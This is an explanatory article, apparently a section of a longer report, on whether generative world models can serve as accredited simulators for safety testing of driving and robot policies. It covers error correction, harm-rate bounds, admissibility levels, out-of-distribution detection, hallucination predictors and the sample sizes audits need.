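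Estimating a success rate requires the average error, the direction of the bias and the counts of false successes and false failures, and correlation can't replace any of these. If a world model's errors are stable, an engineer can correct for them. For example, using the line for Ctrl-World, a predicted rate of 18% becomes $(0.18 - 0.087)/0.919$, or about 10%. But the same correction doesn't apply to another world model, since Veo's predicted rates were too low and Ctrl-World's were too high.

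The line may not even carry over to another policy in the same model. Ctrl-World showed 18% of failures as successes and 14% of successes as failures. If those shares applied to every policy, one that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would appear to succeed 25% of the time, whereas the line gives 18%. The error rates probably vary between policies and tasks, so a new policy still needs a few real trials. The success judge also adds errors, which can differ between world models too.

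Neither ranking policies nor estimating their success rates accurately can put an upper bound on how often a policy causes harm. If a robot touches someone's hand and then picks up the red block, the trial still counts as a success. Two policies could have identical success rates even if one injures someone in 0.1% of trials and the other in 1%.

To limit the rate of harm, an auditor has to count harmful events directly. If none occurs in $n$ independent rollouts, the 95% upper limit on their rate inside the world model is about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 rollouts. The real rate may be higher, because the model can miss harmful events. If it shows only a share $q$ of those that would really happen, the limit becomes

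$$\frac{3}{qn}$$

With $q = 0.5$ the limit is 0.6%, and with $q = 0.1$, close to Vista's recall for real crashes, it is 3%. To estimate $q$, researchers would need a set of real harmful events, or safe physical stand-ins for them, and a count of how many the world model predicts. The two reproduced cases in the Veo study can't provide this estimate, because the team chose them after the model had predicted the harm.

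## When a world model's verdict can count as safety evidence

Before a company can use simulated drives as evidence of safety, it has to show that the simulator is good enough. With a physics simulator, engineers can do this piece by piece. They can measure a real car's stopping distance on a wet track, compare it with the simulated distance, and correct the tyre model's friction value if the two differ. A learned world model has no separate tyre model to check or friction value to correct. Retraining it on wet-road footage might fix the stopping distance but change something else, as Pu and colleagues found with their falling pencils.

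Normally a trusted simulator tests an unproven policy, but when a world model is the simulator, it is unproven too. Oefinger and colleagues call this an inversion of trust. They describe the gap between a world model and reality as immeasurable, because the model generates futures that nobody recorded. That seems too strong, since robotics researchers have compared predicted success rates with real ones. But those comparisons cover only policies and scenes that someone also tried in reality, and the main reason to use a world model is to test those that nobody has tried.

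### What accreditation and SOTIF require

Engineers in safety-critical fields put simulators through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. Validation checks that its results match reality closely enough for a stated purpose, and accreditation is the formal decision to accept the simulator for that purpose. A simulator with unrealistic trees may be good enough to measure braking distances, but not to test whether a camera can spot a child between the trees.

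ISO 21448 is the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that can trigger such harm and search for unknown ones. They also have to state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and treat leaving those conditions as a hazard.

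The designers of a shuttle can decide that it will run only on dry roads below 30 km/h, but a world model's limits depend on its training footage, so someone has to find them by testing.

### What regulators say about simulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two new instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management, a documented safety case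 and on-road monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

Manufacturers can use a new standard, ISO/PAS 34506, to support such a safety case. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The standard covers how well an environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. The scope published by ISO (2026) excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as models of sensors or vehicle dynamics. It's unclear how this exclusion applies to a generative world model, because a single network can simulate the camera, the tyres and the traffic. Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests it doesn't yet cover them fully.

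European Union rules published on EUR-Lex also include criteria for assessing results from virtual tools. But after a UN workshop in May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* listed uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need among the points still to be agreed. Oefinger and colleagues found no existing accreditation procedure for generative world models, so they proposed one.

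### Five levels of admissibility

Their proposal has five levels, and a model must satisfy each one before it can claim the next.

| Level | What it supports | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | No claim about safety, only that the video looks coherent | Visual scores such as FVD |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to different futures | Rollouts that change systematically with the command |
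| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated length of rollout | A description of the training conditions, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can detect failures at or beyond the limits and say whether the policy or the simulator caused them | Known signs of such failures and a procedure for separating the causes |
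| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A world model's verdict counts as safety evidence only at L4. Vista and Epona both meet L1 but not L2, because neither has a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

Conformal prediction is one way to build that detector. An engineer scores each of $n$ familiar scenes by how unusual it looks and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The detector then refuses any new scene that scores above the one in position

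$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of familiar scenes that the engineer is willing to refuse by mistake. With 999 scenes and $\alpha$ = 1%, the cut-off is the 990th score. If a new scene comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the detector refuses it 1% of the time. This guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar scenes. If the score responds mostly to road layout, a familiar junction in thick fog could pass.

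Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient, distinct and in the right order. The order is debatable because Choromanski and colleagues' Veo study compared simulated and real results, as L4 requires, without the detector that L2 requires. That comparison wouldn't count under the proposal. Requiring the detector first is sensible for a policy that may encounter unfamiliar scenes, but it may be too strict for someone who only wants to rank policies on familiar tasks.

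The levels may not be sufficient. A world model can predict success in many cases that fail in reality and still correlate well with real outcomes, and no level explicitly requires the model to predict dangers at the right rate.

### Actions that drivers didn't take

L2 is hard to satisfy partly because recordings show only what followed the actions that drivers took. The training data support a world model's predictions only for combinations of scene and action that are reasonably common in the data. A policy under test may choose other actions, and Oefinger and colleagues call this mismatch the action-coverage gap.

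Suppose a training set has 10,000 clips in which a car cuts in. The drivers braked in 9,990 of them and drove on in 10. If a new policy drives on in 20% of simulated cut-ins, the results of those tests would depend on what the world model learned from 10 clips.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information is missing. Give each clip a weight $w$, equal to how often the new policy takes that action divided by how often the drivers did. The effective number of clips is

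$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The weight is 0.2/0.001 = 200 for each clip in which the driver drove on, and about 0.8 for each of the others. The effective number is therefore about 246, which means the 10,000 clips are roughly as useful for estimating how the new policy would do as 246 clips of that policy itself. A world model may do better than this by learning from similar situations, but only a test can show whether it does.

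Recorded actions can also mislead because drivers choose them for reasons the camera may not capture. A driver might not brake behind a slowing car because they see the queue ahead starting to move. A model trained on many such clips could learn that the car in front speeds up when the ego vehicle doesn't brake. If a reckless policy then failed to brake, the model would show the car in front speeding up out of its way. More footage of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

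Data cleaning can widen the gap by removing rare hazards. In their review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn against removing every statistical outlier from a training set, because emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians are also outliers. They recommend keeping rare but physically plausible hazards and isolating footage whose source or timing nobody can verify.

### Predicting where a model will fail

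If thin training coverage causes faults, it may be possible to predict where they will occur. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using MMBench2, a collection of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other 10 for later.

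They describe three kinds of failure, and attribute all of them to gaps in coverage:

- The model misperceives the scene before predicting anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action.
- The rollout departs from what is physically possible, for example when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

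They then built three warning signals, none of which needs labels or further training. One takes the model's compressed prediction $\hat{z}$, turns it into a picture, compresses the picture again and measures the change:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

A prediction unlike anything in the training data tends not to be reproduced accurately after the round trip. A second signal measures how much the predicted frame changes during the later denoising steps, and a third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task.

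On 9,000 test sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.8. The table shows how well the signals identified two kinds of failure. A rollout counts as divergent if it matches the real frames no better than repeating the last known frame would.

| Predictor | AUC, action ignored | AUC, rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip change | 0.887 | 0.919 |
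| Instability during denoising | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These are good results, but the amount of motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the three signals do. The figures also appear to compare whole tasks, so they show that the signals can identify tasks the model handles badly, but not whether they can identify the dangerous moment in a drive. The number of training frames hardly predicts failure at all. Coverage could still explain the failures, because a complicated game needs more frames than a swinging pendulum, but hours of footage are a poor measure of coverage.

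In driving, disagreement between seeds can also miss faults, because it stays low when every seed produces the same error. Liu and colleagues found that all eleven of their models generated futures that varied too little.

Hansen and Wang also tried to prevent failures. They retrained the part of the model that predicts motion, sampling all tasks equally, and it became more responsive to actions. The same amount of retraining with the original sampling had almost no effect, so the change in sampling probably caused the improvement.

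For the 10 unfamiliar tasks, they collected 50 new recordings per task in several ways, retrained the model on each set and used it for planning. The rollout column shows how much closer the predictions were to the real frames than a repeated last frame was. Planning scores run from 0 to 1.

| New recordings | Rollout gain (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| No action taken | +0.7 | 0.16 |
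| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to trigger the round-trip signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert actions | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Recordings in which nobody acted made the predictions much more accurate but the planning worse. Each planning score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences are weak evidence, but this drop is one of the largest differences in the table. An auditor who checked only prediction accuracy would have approved a change that made planning worse.

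Hansen and Wang tested a small model on simulated tasks without sensor noise, and they leave open whether the results apply to much larger models or real robots. Their round-trip and denoising signals also require access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed systems.

### Was it the policy or the simulator?

Suppose a driving policy hits a cyclist inside a world model. The policy may have failed to avoid a plainly visible cyclist, or the model may have drawn the cyclist in the wrong place. Testers can distinguish these cases if they can recreate the situation in a trusted simulator or on a test track. There, they run the policy with accurate images to see what it does, and separately replay the actions it took in the world model.

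| With accurate images, the policy | Replaying its original actions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistake | Causes the collision | The policy |
| Chooses safely | Causes the collision | Misleading images from the world model |
| Chooses safely | Causes no collision | The world model, which may have invented the collision |
| Makes the same choice | Causes no collision | The world model, which predicted the wrong result |

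These checks need a trustworthy copy of the scene. Testers often lack one, which is why they used a world model, so they can check only a sample of failures.

Swapping one component at a time can also give ambiguous results. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the camera images of a planning system called LaDi-WM. Restoring the last image before each action recovered much of the lost performance, even though the scores the system used to compare futures were still corrupted. The system used that image both as a direct view of the scene and to refine its predictions, so the experiment couldn't show which of these two uses had failed.

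Real failures could help testers learn what a simulator's mistakes look like, but Oefinger and colleagues note that such data are scarce and specific to one kind of machine. A car's near misses, for example, can't show why a robot drops a mug. The researchers suggest using records of disengagements, in which a human takes over from the driving software. Drivers often take over before anything happens, so many of these records don't show whether the car would have crashed.

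### How many scenes a safety claim needs

Even a faultless audit leaves room for a substantial fault rate. The limit of about $3/n$ for harmful events in robot tests applies to any kind of fault. It comes from the chance of seeing no fault in $n$ independent scenes, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true rate is $p$. The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

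For 200 scenes the limit is 1.5%, or about one fault in every 67 scenes. To show with the same confidence that an event happens less than once in a million scenes, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

scenes with no such event. If one occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

A rate of one event per million four-second scenes is also less strict than it sounds. It equals one event in about 1,100 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one roughly every hour.

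Generating three million clips is feasible. It would take 100 machines about eight days at 23 seconds per clip, the speed of the neutral world model from the Wisconsin crash study. Checking the clips is harder, because people would need 100,000 hours at two minutes per clip. An automatic judge would be faster, but if it caught only 70% of faults, the auditor would need about 4.3 million clips to support the same claim. The scenes also have to be independent, so extra rollouts from the same scene don't count.

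Auditors can reduce the number of scenes they need by concentrating on situations where a fault matters. Suppose pedestrians step out in one scene in 10,000, and the auditor wants to bound how often the model loses such a pedestrian. A limit of one in a million across all scenes is then the same as a limit of 1% across scenes where a pedestrian steps out, and the auditor needs only 299 of those scenes without a fault to support it. This works only if the figure of one in 10,000 is right and the 299 scenes are typical of their kind. It also doesn't cover faults in other situations, such as a pedestrian who vanishes while standing at the kerb.

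### How audits age

Recordings become less useful as tests once they are public. Developers may train new models on footage from nuScenes or another standard test set, deliberately or because it was part of a larger collection. A model could then reproduce the recorded future from memory. Outsiders can't check whether a model trained on the footage unless the developer discloses the training data. Auditors can instead use recordings made after the model's release. They can also command an action different from the recorded one, so that the memorized future is the wrong answer.

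The models also change faster than researchers audit them. Much of the detailed evidence about driving concerns Vista, a model from 2024. Oefinger and colleagues chose it partly because they needed models that have open weights and accept a commanded path. GAIA-3 and Waymo's world model, which their makers use to test real driving software, don't have open weights.

An audit of one version of a world model may not apply to the next. Retraining can change how well the model follows commands, and using fewer denoising steps can make its ranking of policies unreliable. In October 2026, the Netherlands submitted a proposal to a UN group that would regulate AI in vehicles through company processes, without requiring a new approval for each model update (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If regulators treated world models the same way, they would depend on companies to repeat the relevant tests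 after every change.

Monitoring on the road could help keep the evidence current. The new UN rules require manufacturers to track how automated vehicles perform after deployment. Engineers could run the world model from the start of each new incident and check whether its predictions include what happened. If the model was finished before an incident occurred, that incident couldn't have been in its training data.

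### What a small audit can still settle

An audit too small to prove a model safe can still show that it is unsuitable. How much a single fault proves depends on the fault rate the company claims. If the company claims that serious faults occur less than once in a million scenes, and this is true, the chance of finding one in 200 random scenes is at most 0.02%, so one confirmed fault is strong evidence against the claim. One fault in 200 scenes would be consistent with a claim that the rate is below 2%.

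When a model fails often enough, even a small test can rule out a use. Vista missed 91 of 100 crashes half a second before impact, so that version is too unreliable to confirm that an action is safe, however old the test is. It may still suit other uses, such as generating footage of ordinary traffic for an object detector, but that would need a test of whether the labels match the pictures.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a shift in evaluation from visual quality towards interaction and the decisions that depend on the predictions. Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) also supports judging a model by the decisions that depend on it, because under VV&A a simulator is accepted only for a stated use.

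Test results for one decision may not hold for another. Hansen and Wang point out that their planning scores mainly measure accuracy around the states that matter for the task. A cautious driving planner might never consider overtaking before a bend, so a world model could pass every test with that planner and still mispredict what happens when the car overtakes there. If a company later switches to a bolder planner, it needs to test the world model again on the manoeuvres that the new planner considers.
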